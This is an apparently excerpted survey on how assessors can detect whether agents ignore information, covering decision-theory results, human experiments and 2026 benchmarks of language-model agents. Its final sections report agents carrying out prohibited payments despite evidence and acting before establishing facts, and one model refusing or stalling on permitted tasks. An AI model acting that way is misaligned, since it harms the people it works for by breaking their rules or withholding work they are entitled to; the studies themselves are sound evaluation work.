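For example, suppose a machine can end the week running, under repair or scrapped. From the yard, the agent can have the machine end up running or under repair, and it chooses running. From the workshop, the agent has the same two options and chooses repair. If both choices are optimal, the two outcomes must be equally good. If the agent also chooses inconsistently between repair and scrapping, its choices can all be optimal only if it is indifferent among the three outcomes.

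The theorem refutes the claim that coherence never rules out any behaviour, but it depends heavily on assumptions that don't come from the agent's choices. Someone has to decide which features belong to the final state. If these include the agent's memories or a full log of its acts, different routes will lead to different final states, and the inconsistency may disappear. The theorem also gives the wrong result for agents with goals like that of the author who wants their book to have a reader every year.

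The theorem doesn't cover the machine test either, because it assumes an agent that knows exactly where each act leads, and such an agent has nothing to learn from a test. Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof breaks down if the agent is uncertain about its current state. But we can use the same restriction on utility without the theorem. If the agent cares only about what finally happens to the machine and how much money it has left, a plan to buy the test and replace the part regardless of the result is still dominated, and no prior would make it rational. The verdict still depends on the agent having those goals, and the assessor needs evidence of what the agent would have done after a "faulty" result.

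### Acts that depend on the same information

Another approach is to look for dependence between acts. Thomas Kwa points out that a coherent agent's acts should carry information about one another. If someone trades three apples for two bananas, this is evidence that she won't trade three bananas for two apples, given some initial view of what she is likely to want. Acts that respond to the same observation should also be related. If a juggler's vision might be reversed, the movements of one arm are evidence about the movements of the other, because a reversal would affect both.

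Suppose an agent tests many machines like the one in our example. After each result, it decides whether to replace the part and whether to order a spare. If it uses the result for both decisions, they will vary together, even if it reads "sound" as "faulty" and vice versa. We can measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one decision reduces our uncertainty about the other. If the result is "sound" 58% of the time and both decisions follow it exactly, their mutual information is about 0.98 bits. If the agent replaces the part every time, the mutual information is zero.

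An assessor can therefore gather evidence that the agent used the results without knowing how the agent interpreted them. The evidence is weaker if something else, such as a manager's instructions, could have influenced both decisions. It also doesn't show that the agent used the results well. The choices of Skyrms's compulsive loser, who always picks the worst act, would depend on the results as much as a sensible agent's. Choices that don't depend on the results can also be reasonable, since an agent with the 55% test should replace the part whatever the result. To call the agent irrational, the assessor would still need to know something about its goals and how much it trusted the test.

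### Evidence other than the choice itself

Shah infers the agent's utilities from its acts. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence also depends on the beliefs and preferences the agent actually has. An incoherent agent may therefore behave in ways that an observer could explain as coherent.

In one of her examples, a software assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. There may be nothing wrong with these choices if the assistant preferred to keep talking to the sales bot. But if it was only trying to get a good membership and save money, and it weighted these aims differently in each decision, it is incoherent by its own standards and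 has a reason to change.

Grace also compares two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit and talk, and one with a couple who cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect different things to happen next.

Ngo objects that Grace has not explained how to identify preferences without referring back to behaviour. Grace suggests in a footnote that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce acts that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo compares expected utility to a game character's health points, which have some connection with real health but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

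This is a fair objection to treating utility as a well-understood feature of minds. But inferring preferences from behaviour is circular only if the assessor relies on the behaviour under judgement. How the agent treated other machines, or what it was willing to pay for other tests, is separate evidence. A verdict based on that evidence is conditional on the agent having had the same goals on those occasions, which it might not have had.

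Judging an agent over time makes it easier to gather separate evidence for its earlier and later credences. Before the test, an assessor could offer the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the part is faulty, with a refund if the result is "faulty". If the agent considers 0.069 a fair price, this suggests that its credence in a fault given "sound" is 0.069. Suppose the result is "sound", and the agent now considers 0.4 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the part is faulty, with no refund. This suggests that its credence in a fault is now 0.4. Each inference assumes that the agent's bets match its credences at that moment. Neither assumes that its earlier and later credences fit together, so the assessor can discover that they don't. Even an interpretivist, who thinks that people are always coherent at a single moment, could accept this method.

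The agent could still be rational if it learned something else between the two offers, or if it values the tickets for reasons unrelated to the money they pay. The assessor has to check for these possibilities or state as a condition that neither holds.

Asking the agent works in a similar way. Suppose it says before the test that the tester is right nine times out of ten, that a result of "sound" means the part is sound, and that it cares only about the costs and the machine. The assessor has to assume that the agent is sincere and uses words in the ordinary way. Either assumption could be wrong, but neither presupposes that the agent will act on the result. If the agent then reads "sound" and replaces the part, its earlier statements count against all three interpretations that would have excused it.

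Evidence about internal states could play the same role if we knew how to interpret it, though Ngo doubts that we can generally infer an agent's beliefs from its internal representations. Without such evidence, or any surviving statements or earlier bets, the assessor has only a record of the agent's acts and must assume something about the agent. Some economic tests assume particular utilities and allow the agent to have had any information.

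## How to detect inconsistency from a record of actions

An assessor may know what every outcome is worth to an agent without knowing what the agent believed or learned. For this situation, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, propose a standard that is generous about the agent's beliefs and information but takes its preferences as fixed. They call a sequence of actions rationalizable if, for some prior belief and some stream of information, the agent would have an optimal plan with some chance of producing those actions.

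### The investor and the waiting firm

In the first example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if she completes both rounds and conditions turn out to be good, and nothing otherwise.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invests, then pulls back | −1 | −1 |
| Invests in both rounds | 2 | −2 |

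A single record of an investor investing and then pulling back does not show that she was incompetent, or that she planned to do both no matter what. Such a plan would be dominated, because she would do better not to invest, whatever the conditions. But she may have had good news before the first round and bad news before the second. In that case, the first payment gave her a chance to earn 2, and she gave up when that chance became too small.

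In the second example, a firm has to choose between technologies X and Y. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait and choose later, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If it waits, it can get at most 5δ, whereas tossing a coin between X and Y at the start has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right. Waiting therefore cannot be rational if δ is below 4/5. If δ is 4/5 or more, waiting is rationalizable, because the firm might have thought X and Y equally likely to be right and expected to find out which was before choosing.

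### Deviation rules

De Oliveira and Lamba use deviation rules to separate the two cases in general. A deviation rule replaces each sequence of actions an agent might have been going to take with another, possibly random, sequence. The replacement for today's action can depend on today's and earlier actions, but not on later ones. The rule "If you were going to wait, toss a coin now" is therefore allowed, but "Choose now whatever you would have chosen after waiting" is not, because the firm does not yet know what it would have chosen.

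A deviation rule truly dominates an observed sequence **a** if it meets two conditions:

u(D(**a**), s) > u(**a**, s) for every state s, and

u(D(**b**), s) ≥ u(**b**, s) for every sequence **b** and every state s.

To truly dominate a sequence of actions, a deviation rule must improve on what the agent did in every state and never make any other sequence worse. By Theorem 1, a sequence is not rationalizable if and only if some deviation rule truly dominates it.

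No such rule exists for the investor. A rule that stops her from investing when she was going to invest and then pull back must also stop her when she was going to invest twice, because the two sequences begin the same way. In good conditions, that would cost her 2.

One half of the proof shows that a plan cannot be optimal if it gives some chance of following a sequence that a rule truly dominates. Whatever its information, the agent could apply the rule to its own plan, and it would gain whenever the sequence came up and never lose. The other half shows that if there is room for improvement under every possible prior and stream of information, a single rule gives an improvement under all of them. De Oliveira and Lamba first show that they need to consider only information that takes the form of recommended actions, then apply a result similar to the minimax theorem of game theory. In practice,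 an assessor can look for the rule with a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, without searching through every stream of information the agent might have had.

The verdict depends on the agent's attitude to risk. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that more sequences become rationalizable as an agent becomes more risk averse. For example, if the firm's utility is the square root of its payoff, the coin toss is worth as much to it as a certain 3.94, so it can justify waiting with δ as low as 0.79. An assessor who overestimates an agent's tolerance for risk may wrongly judge a sensible choice irrational.

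### From one record to many

All three of the investor's possible sequences are rationalizable, so no single record could show that she was irrational. A large number of records might. Suppose many executives face the same problem, and a share f of those who invest go on to pull back. Even if everyone who continues succeeds, investing pays on average

2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f.

Not investing pays 0, so investing can be rational only if f is at most 2/3.

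De Oliveira and Lamba show that the share can reach 2/3. Suppose the executives start out thinking that good and bad conditions are equally likely. After the first round, a third of them learn that conditions are good and continue. For the rest, the chance of good conditions drops to 1/4, which makes pulling back as good as continuing. By the same method, at most a fraction 3 − 2/δ of the firms can rationally wait and then choose X, which is half of them if δ is 0.8 and about 78% if δ is 0.9.

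These limits require more assumptions than Theorem 1. The executives must have the same utilities, and their credences must match how often good conditions occur. Their information can differ in quality but must be independent across executives. If they all face the same market and read the same newspaper, good news followed by bad could lead them all to invest and then pull back without any of them making a mistake.

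### Applying the test to the machine part

De Oliveira and Lamba also assume that an agent's information does not depend on what it does. This is reasonable for the executive if the news would have come out anyway, but not for the machine test, because the agent sees a result only if it buys the test. If we kept the assumption, "skip the test, then do whatever you were going to do" would be a valid deviation rule. It would save the agent 5 in every state, so we would have to conclude that buying a test is always irrational.

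Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, drop the assumption. They ask what an analyst can predict about several players who act in stages if the analyst knows the rules of the game but not what else the players learn. Their example is a central bank's weekly auctions, where the format is public but the banks' information is private. They let what a player learns depend on players' earlier actions. Their result generalizes the characterization in an early draft of de Oliveira and Lamba's paper. De Oliveira and Lamba say that it extends their Theorem 1, but that nobody has yet extended their general results about populations in the same way.

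We can still get a limit for the machine by comparing the purchase with one alternative. Without the test, an agent can always replace the part and get 70. With the test, it gets 65 if it replaces the part and at most 95 if it runs the machine. If f is the share of buyers who replace the part, buying can be optimal only if

65f + 95(1 − f) ≥ 70,

so f is at most 5/6. This holds however good the test is. Buyers with a perfect test and a credence of 5/6 in a fault would be just willing to buy it, and would replace the part exactly that often.

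If the test costs c instead of 5, the limit becomes 1 − c/30. The assessor therefore learns less when the test is cheaper, and a free test sets no limit at all. If c is above 21, even a single purchase is irrational, because the agent could have skipped the test and replaced the part with probability 0.7. Its expected payoff would then have been 79 if the part was sound and 49 if it was faulty, which is more than even a perfect test would have left it with in either state.

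A single record of an agent that pays 5 for the test and replaces the part doesn't show inconsistency, since the result may have been "faulty". If the agent buys the test for many machines, though, the assessor can judge the records together. An agent that meets the assumptions has at most a 5/6 chance of replacing each part, so the chance that it replaces 17 in a row is below 5%. If the assessor also knows that the agent has a credence of 0.4 in each fault and trusts the test to be right 90% of the time, the probability of each replacement should be 0.42, and four in a row, rather than 17, are enough to bring the chance below 5%.

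A mixed population is harder to judge. Suppose some buyers ignore the 90% test and always replace the part, while the others follow it and replace 42% of the time. The overall share of replacements would not exceed 5/6 until more than about 71% of buyers were ignoring their results. A bad batch of parts could also produce "faulty" results everywhere and push the share above 5/6 even if no buyer ignored a result.

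The assessor can do better by finding out which parts were faulty. If more than 70% of the replaced parts were sound, the buyers should have run those machines. The limit on replacements also becomes stricter if some of the machines they ran had faulty parts. For instance, if only 90% of the machines they ran had sound parts, running was worth 85 on average after subtracting the price of the test, and buying the test could be optimal only if f was at most 3/4.

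### Tests on stated beliefs

If a record includes an agent's credences as well as its acts, the assessor can check whether the credences have the martingale property. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 that each of many machines has a fault. After the machines are tested, its credences should still average about 0.4. If they average 0.5, the agent could have predicted that its credence would rise on average, and should have started with a higher one.

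The average can hide mistakes that cancel out. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a related test from the idea that people who keep changing their minds ought to be learning something. They define movement from a credence of p to q as (q − p)², and uncertainty at p as p(1 − p), which is highest at a credence of 1/2 and zero at certainty. Over any period, expected movement should equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.

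To see why, we can subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

When the agent is at p, the first factor on the right is fixed. By the martingale property, the expected value of q is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero.

In the machine example, the agent moves from 0.4 to 0.857 after "faulty" and to 0.069 after "sound".

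| Result | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 0.42 | 0.209 | 0.122 |
| "Sound" | 0.58 | 0.110 | 0.064 |
| Weighted average | | 0.151 | 0.089 |

Uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and falls to 0.089 on average. The reduction is 0.151, the same as the movement.

Augenblick and Rabin connect departures from this equality with familiar biases. If an agent makes a single update from a correct starting credence, overreacting to new evidence or neglecting the base rate produces too much movement for the uncertainty it removes, while underreacting or holding on too firmly to the starting credence produces too little. If an agent knows that one part in ten is faulty but treats the 90% test as if it were right only 75% of the time, its expected movement is 0.007 and its expected reduction in uncertainty is 0.028.

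This agent might not be incoherent. If it believes the tester is right 75% of the time, it is updating correctly from a false belief. It expects a "faulty" result 30% of the time but gets one 18% of the time. This check compares credences with what actually happens, so an agent can fail it because of bad information as well as bad reasoning. To tell which, the assessor would have to find out how accurate the agent thought the tester was beforehand.

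One can avoid this problem by asking only whether some view of the evidence would make the agent's credences coherent. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang 2026) reports a result of this kind by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. For a single hypothesis, it means that an agent's credences can fit Bayes's rule whenever its starting credence lies between the lowest and highest credences it might move to. Almost any response to the machine test meets this condition. An agent that moved from 0.4 to 0.5 after "faulty" and to 0.45 after "sound" would fail, because its credence would rise whatever it read.

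### How much data these tests need

Augenblick and Rabin show that an agent's changes of mind about a single question can be suspicious. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probability. If a rational agent starts at 1/2 and eventually learns the answer, its expected total movement is 1/4. Movement is never negative, so the chance of a total of 5 or more cannot exceed 5%. They also prove a stricter version, which lowers the threshold for that 5% chance from 5 to 2.69. An agent that keeps swinging between near certainty in one answer and near certainty in the other will soon exceed this threshold.

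Too little movement is never suspicious in a single case. For example, if a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, each day without one makes an observer slightly more confident that he will win. Over enough days, the observer's confidence can rise from 1/2 to certainty in tiny, justified steps, with almost no total movement. An assessor who suspects that an agent has ignored evidence therefore needs more than one case.

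With many cases, the assessor can compare average movement with the average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the usual statistical approximation only when total movement is at least 3. An agent that uses the machine test properly produces 0.151 of movement per test, so it would need about 20 tests to reach 3. Large errors in recording credences inflate movement and can make a careful agent look erratic.

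The movement test cannot detect any mistake an agent makes in moving away from a credence of 1/2, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero there. An agent that always moved from 1/2 to 3/4 would pass it, although it would clearly fail the simpler check on averages. An assessor also cannot use an agent's expectations about a quantity, such as the cost of a repair, in place of its credences without knowing how uncertain the agent is about that quantity. An expected cost that swings between 1 and 99 looks erratic if the real cost must lie between 0 and 100, but it may be reasonable if the cost could run into the thousands.

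### The agent that never moves

The agent that most concerns us reads the result and keeps its credence at 0.4. It has the martingale property, just as it satisfied Reflection. It also passes Augenblick and Rabin's test, because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero.

Waiting for the agent to learn the truth, for example by opening the casing and finding out whether the part is faulty, is not enough by itself to detect inconsistency.

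| | Expected movement at the test | Expected movement on opening the casing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that uses the result | 0.151 | 0.089 | 0.24 |
| Agent that ignores the result | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Both agents end up certain, and the expected total movement in each agent's beliefs equals its starting uncertainty. The second agent's beliefs move only at the end.

The assessor can detect this agent's inconsistency with a stronger form of the martingale property. An agent's next change of credence should be unpredictable from anything it already knows, including the test result. The assessor can therefore sort the cases by test result and check how the agent's credence changed when it opened the casing.

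| Result | Average change if the agent used the result | Average change if the agent ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 0 | +0.457 |
| "Sound" | 0 | −0.331 |

If the agent ignored the results, its credence tends to rise after "faulty" and fall after "sound". The two changes cancel in the overall average, so the simpler check misses them. If the agent never opens the casing, the assessor can open it and compare the agent's last credence with the truth.

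This check shows that the result contained information the agent did not use. But an agent that had always thought the tester worthless would produce the same table, so the assessor still needs evidence that this agent trusted the tester.

### When information is costly

An agent might say that it did not use a result because understanding it took too much effort. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, looked for a way to distinguish irrational mistakes from a sensible decision to save effort on learning. Their test requires data on how often an agent takes each action in each state, for several sets of payoffs. The agent's choices are consistent with some cost of information exactly when they satisfy two conditions.

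The "no improving action switches" condition requires that an agent cannot gain by switching from one action to another every time it takes the first. For example, if 80% of the machine parts an agent replaces are sound, it could gain by running all those machines without replacing the parts, so it has misused whatever information it had.

"No improving attention cycles" requires that the agent could not raise its total payoff by reassigning the information it gathers among its decisions. Suppose the agent looks after a large machine with the usual payoffs and a small one with payoffs a tenth as big. Each has a 40% chance of a fault. The agent chooses correctly 65% of the time for the large machine and 90% of the time for the small one.

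| | Large machine | Small machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention as the agent divides it | 71.9 | 8.3 | 80.2 |
| Attention the other way round | 83.4 | 7.2 | 90.6 |

The agent would gain about 10.4 by studying the large machine as carefully as it now studies the small one, and the small one only as carefully as it now studies the large one. It would still gather the same two pieces of information, so its total cost would not change if each kind of information costs the same for either machine. Under that condition, no assumption about the cost of information can justify how the agent divides its attention.

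An agent that never takes in any information can satisfy both conditions. It always replaces the part, the best act at a credence of 0.4, and it has no information to reassign. The assessor would have to accept that learning might take it too much effort. But an agent that finds every result too much effort to read has no reason to keep buying tests for these decisions. The assessor could still judge it irrational from its purchases, since it would replace the part every time, which exceeds the limit of 5/6.

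### Any subjective reading of the signals

The tests on beliefs do not show how the agent interpreted what it saw. Noor and Yang restate a theorem that addresses this, and credit Paolo Ghirardato (2002) with the earliest formal version. The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, with the same utilities, before and after the signal.

Dynamic consistency, in their version, concerns pairs of arrangements that differ only in what the agent gets if a particular signal arrives. Suppose the agent will get f in one arrangement and g in the other. If it prefers the first arrangement beforehand, it must still prefer f to g once the signal has arrived. The theorem says that an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if there are likelihoods π(e | s), one for each signal e and state s, such that

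P_new(s) = π(e | s) × P_old(s) / Σ π(e | s′) × P_old(s′),

where the sum runs over every state s′. This is Bayes's rule, with the agent's own view of how the signals arise in place of the official one.

An agent that stays at 0.4 after both results may therefore be dynamically consistent, if it never thought the test informative. But by the theorem, the agent's earlier preferences also fix its likelihoods uniquely, so it cannot choose a convenient interpretation of the results afterwards. Suppose that before the test it priced a ticket on a fault, refundable after a "faulty" result, at 0.069. If it then stays at 0.4 after a "sound" result, neither a different interpretation of the results nor an unusual prior would make it consistent. However, ordinary records rarely include bets of this kind.

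Noor and Yang also show how to test the excuse that the agent did not fully trust its source. Suppose an agent is offered two testers and thinks each has an even chance of working as advertised, and otherwise shows "sound" or "faulty" at random. Tester A is the usual 90% test. Tester B usually leaves its display blank, but shows "sound" for 9% of sound parts and 1% of faulty ones. With either tester, a sound part is nine times as likely as a faulty one to produce a "sound" result, so an agent with complete trust should respond to that result in the same way.

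| | Credence in a fault after "sound" from A | Credence in a fault after "sound" from B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trust | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Half trust | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The distrustful agent gives less weight to tester B because a working tester would rarely show "sound", so that result makes it more likely that this one is broken. Noor and Yang compare this to a text message asking for money. We worry about a relative who sends one, but we suspect a scam when it comes from an acquaintance, who would rarely ask.

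They prove that an agent that violates this one property of Bayesian updating and keeps the others behaves exactly like a Bayesian with limited trust. An agent that claims distrust but responds equally weakly to both testers does not fit this account. This kind of limited trust also does not easily explain the purchase. As with the flat battery, the agent should replace the part after tester A reports "sound" only if its trust is below about 0.27, but it should pay 5 for the test only if its trust is at least about 0.54.

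### What each test needs

| Test | What the assessor needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of actions | The agent's utilities | Conduct that no information would justify, such as paying more than 21 for the machine test | An agent that buys the test for 5 and ignores the result |
| Shares in a population | Utilities, independent cases, and credences that match real frequencies | More than 5/6 of buyers replacing the part | Buyers who ignore results among others who use them |
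| Average change in credence | Credences before and after many tests | A predictable rise or fall | An agent that never moves |
| Movement and uncertainty | The same, with total movement of at least 3 | Overreaction and underreaction | Mistakes that start from a credence of 1/2, and an agent that never moves |
| Later changes sorted by result | The results, and credences before and after the agent learns more | Information the agent did not use | Whether the agent had trusted the test |
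| Conditions for costly information | Utilities, the true states, and choices under several sets of payoffs | Acts the agent could improve by switching, and misdirected attention | An agent that never pays attention |
| Dynamic consistency | Bets made before the result that depend on it, and bets made afterwards | Updates that no reading of the signals explains | An agent that was wrong to distrust a good test |

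## What tests on people and language models have found

Unlike someone working from an ordinary record, an experimenter can decide what there is to learn, check that the agent received it, and offer the same choice to others who did not have to ask for the information. To show that an agent irrationally ignored information, she still has to establish that the agent judged it relevant, received it, then acted as if it had not received it, and had no excuse. No experiment described here establishes all of this for a single agent. The best-known experiments on people show them seeking information they do not need, or giving it too much weight once they have it. Tests on language models come closer, because some models ask for a fact, get it, and then fail to act on it properly.

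### Paying to learn an exam result

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just sat a tough exam and could buy a cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer would end the next day, but a $5 fee would keep it open for one more day. Some students imagined that they had passed, others that they had failed, and the rest that they would not learn the result until that extra day.

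| | Buy the holiday | Do not buy it | Pay $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (67 students) | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed (67 students) | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result not yet known (66 students) | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Students who knew their exam result wanted the holiday in Hawaii about equally often whether they had passed or failed, but most of those who didn't know would have paid to wait until they found out. Tversky and Shafir argue that people look for a reason to choose. A student who has passed can go to celebrate and one who has failed can go to recover, but one who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet.

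Students had a good reason to pay for the result if they would buy the holiday after one result and decline it after the other. Only 12% declined after failing and 16% after passing, so if the groups were alike, roughly 28% of students at most were in this position. At least 33% would therefore have paid for some other reason. Some may have wanted more time, since about 30% of the students who already knew their result also chose to pay.

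The students in the study only said they would pay to learn a result. None of them received it, so the study could not test whether they would ignore it. For an assessor, the lesson is that paying for information can be poor evidence that it might have changed the payer's choice.

The holiday result has held up better than a companion result about gambling. Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had played a gamble with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. 69% said they would play again if they had won and 59% if they had lost, but only 36% if they did not yet know the result. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, could not reproduce this pattern. Ziano and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Tversky and Shafir's (1992) Disjunction Effect*, repeated both problems with 890 people online and found the effect for the holiday but not for the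 gamble. Comparing groups cannot show how any one person's answers fit together, but they also had some people answer every version of a problem and found similar results.

### Information that gains weight because someone asked for it

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, gave people the information they had asked for. In one problem, participants played a loan officer considering a mortgage for a recent graduate with a good job and a solid credit history. One group learned that the applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000, and 71% rejected the application. The other group learned that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and could decide at once or wait for the correct figure. Most waited and then learned that it was $5,000. Only 21% of those who waited rejected the application.

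Both groups ended up with the same facts. Someone who would reject an applicant because of a $5,000 debt didn't need the correct figure, since a larger debt would only strengthen the case for rejection. But after wondering whether the debt was $25,000, people seem to have treated the smaller figure as good news.

Those who chose to wait may have been more lenient from the start, but this cannot explain the whole difference. If more than half of the second group waited, and 21% of those who waited rejected the application, then fewer than 61% of the second group rejected it, even if everyone who decided at once did.

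*The Beguiling Pursuit of More Information* (Redelmeier, Shafir and Aujla, 2001) reports a similar pattern among 1,206 clinicians. In one scenario, 171 dialysis nurses considered donating a kidney. Of those who knew from the start that they were a suitable donor, 44% were willing. When the scenario instead had nurses decide to take a compatibility test before learning that they were suitable, 65% were willing. The researchers found similar differences among urologists deciding on surgery for prostate cancer and academic physicians managing a patient with chest pain.

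These experiments show that people sought the information, received it and then used it, so it would be false to say they ignored it. Someone who waits for the figure, reads $5,000 and approves the mortgage looks entirely consistent. Only the comparison with people who had the figure all along suggests that something has gone wrong, and an assessor with a record of one person's requests and decisions could not make that comparison.

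### Agents that come across a solution and leave it

A language model is a system trained to predict text. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it issue commands, read the output and continue until it finishes a task. Researchers can run such an agent many times from the same starting point and can often read the reasoning it writes before each command.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three existing benchmarks and placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email). They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that they had trained further, and each model attempted each task ten times.

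| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened, ran or requested it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, the documentation stated that one command would return the complete solution to the task. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this statement in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

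"Coming across" the solution usually meant seeing its file name or description, so these agents resemble someone who knows that a test result is in a drawer but never opens it. By Good's argument about records, reading the solution would have been worthwhile, provided that the agent understood it.

The researchers checked several possible reasons why agents saw a solution but didn't use it. They had GLM-4.7 classify two of the models' reasoning in these runs. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of these runs. The agents could also use a solution when someone pointed it out. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b normally opened the solution file in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when a message prompted it to reflect on what it had just seen, and to 95% when the task told it to run the file.

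The study does not establish that the agents ever judged the solution relevant. In most of the runs that GLM-4.7 classified, the agent's reasoning either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it only in passing. The clearest cases of an agent disregarding its own judgement would be runs in which it planned to investigate the file but did not. These made up at most 3.1% of the classified runs on any benchmark, or less than 1% of all runs.

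On Terminal-Bench, the instructions told the agent to investigate every file it found, so an agent that left the solution unopened disobeyed them. But the instructions' writer, not the agent, had judged that every file was worth investigating. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents did not register the solution as relevant. If so, the agents failed to respond to a good reason, which is a substantive failure, but they did not contradict anything they had earlier thought.

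### Agents that ask first and act anyway

An agent's request for a missing fact is better evidence that it earlier judged the fact relevant. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of tasks. The user asks for the same action in both versions, but the facts differ so that the action is allowed in one and prohibited in the other. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The person who approved the payment may authorise up to $50,000 in the first version and only $30,000 in the second.

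The researchers then removed facts such as this limit from the agent's usual sources. The agent could recover them by querying a separate audit tool, and any valid query returned every missing fact. The researchers tested ten models, and the table gives the results for six of them. The first two columns cover the prohibited versions.

| Model | Asks for the missing facts | Asks, then properly holds back | Carries out a prohibited action when no facts are missing |
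|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83.4% | 82.9% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.7% | 86.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 48.4% | 47.3% | 5.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Flash | 49.4% | 37.3% | 28.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43.2% | 16.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.3% | 5.5% | 77.3% |

GPT-6-Luna almost always held back from acting after asking for evidence, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro did so in fewer than 40% of cases. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's gap of 27 percentage points is an upper limit on how often it acted against evidence it had asked for, because the gap also includes runs in which it made an invalid call or never finished.

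Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the full charge of irrationality. The agent asked for the fact and got it, and in some runs it then took an action that was prohibited given that fact. Several excuses also look weak, because the tool returned correct values, the situation did not change during the task, and the agent had little time to forget, since no run could last longer than 12 steps.

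Two doubts remain. The query took the agent only one step, and the value-of-information theorem implies that an agent can reasonably look at free information without expecting it to matter. MiMo-V2.5-Pro may also have often failed to see that a payment of $42,800 exceeds a limit of $30,000, or that this matters. As the last column of the table shows, it carried out the prohibited action in 59.3% of tasks even when its usual sources contained all the facts and it didn't need to ask for any. Such a misunderstanding would be a serious mistake, but the agent would not have knowingly set the information aside.

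An agent that always refuses will look careful whenever the action is prohibited, so its fault shows only in versions where the action is permitted. GPT-6-Luna did very well in the prohibited versions, but it recovered the facts and completed the task in only 35.6% of the permitted ones.

Some of these refusals had a stated reason. In one task, GPT-6-Luna checked whether an invoice for €68,250 had already been paid and learned that it had not. It then stopped to ask for confirmation that the invoice belonged to the supplier, because the invoice record did not name the supplier. The benchmark counted this as a failure, but the agent had used the answer to its first question and raised a second. GPT-6-Luna also completed only 51.0% of permitted tasks when no facts were missing. Much of its reluctance therefore had nothing to do with ignoring information it had asked for.

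Zhang and colleagues warn that their results for GPT-6-Luna and Claude-Haiku-5.5, both fast variants, may not apply to larger models in the same families. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) included larger models in a second benchmark, described in *From Evidence to Action*. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 alongside GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 131 cases that called for a single action, between 37% and 67% of the agents that acted did so before they had established everything they needed to know. Agents that had all the evidence when they acted chose the correct action 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations, and 83% of the time in the tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with one of its harnesses.

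On these tasks, the models acted too early much more often than they acted against evidence they already had. But the second set of figures leaves out agents that gathered the evidence and then did nothing, so it cannot show how often agents ignored permission to act.

Lin and colleagues also made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash on them. The agents still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though this does not prove that they noticed it was missing. They seem to have thought the record worth looking for and then acted without it, which is also a fault, but a different one from ignoring information they had received. In 22 cases, the researchers could instead alter a record so that it ruled out the action, and this made the agents 55 to 70 percentage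 points less likely to act.

### What models report and what they do

An agent might also know a fact when it chooses and fail to act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,194 decisions by one model, gpt-oss-20b, in a small maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze but had no record of its earlier moves.

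The researchers describe three failures in which the model walked into a wall, even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same position. Three illustrative cases do not show how common this is. The model also gave these reports in response to separate queries, so it may not have had that fact available when it chose its move.

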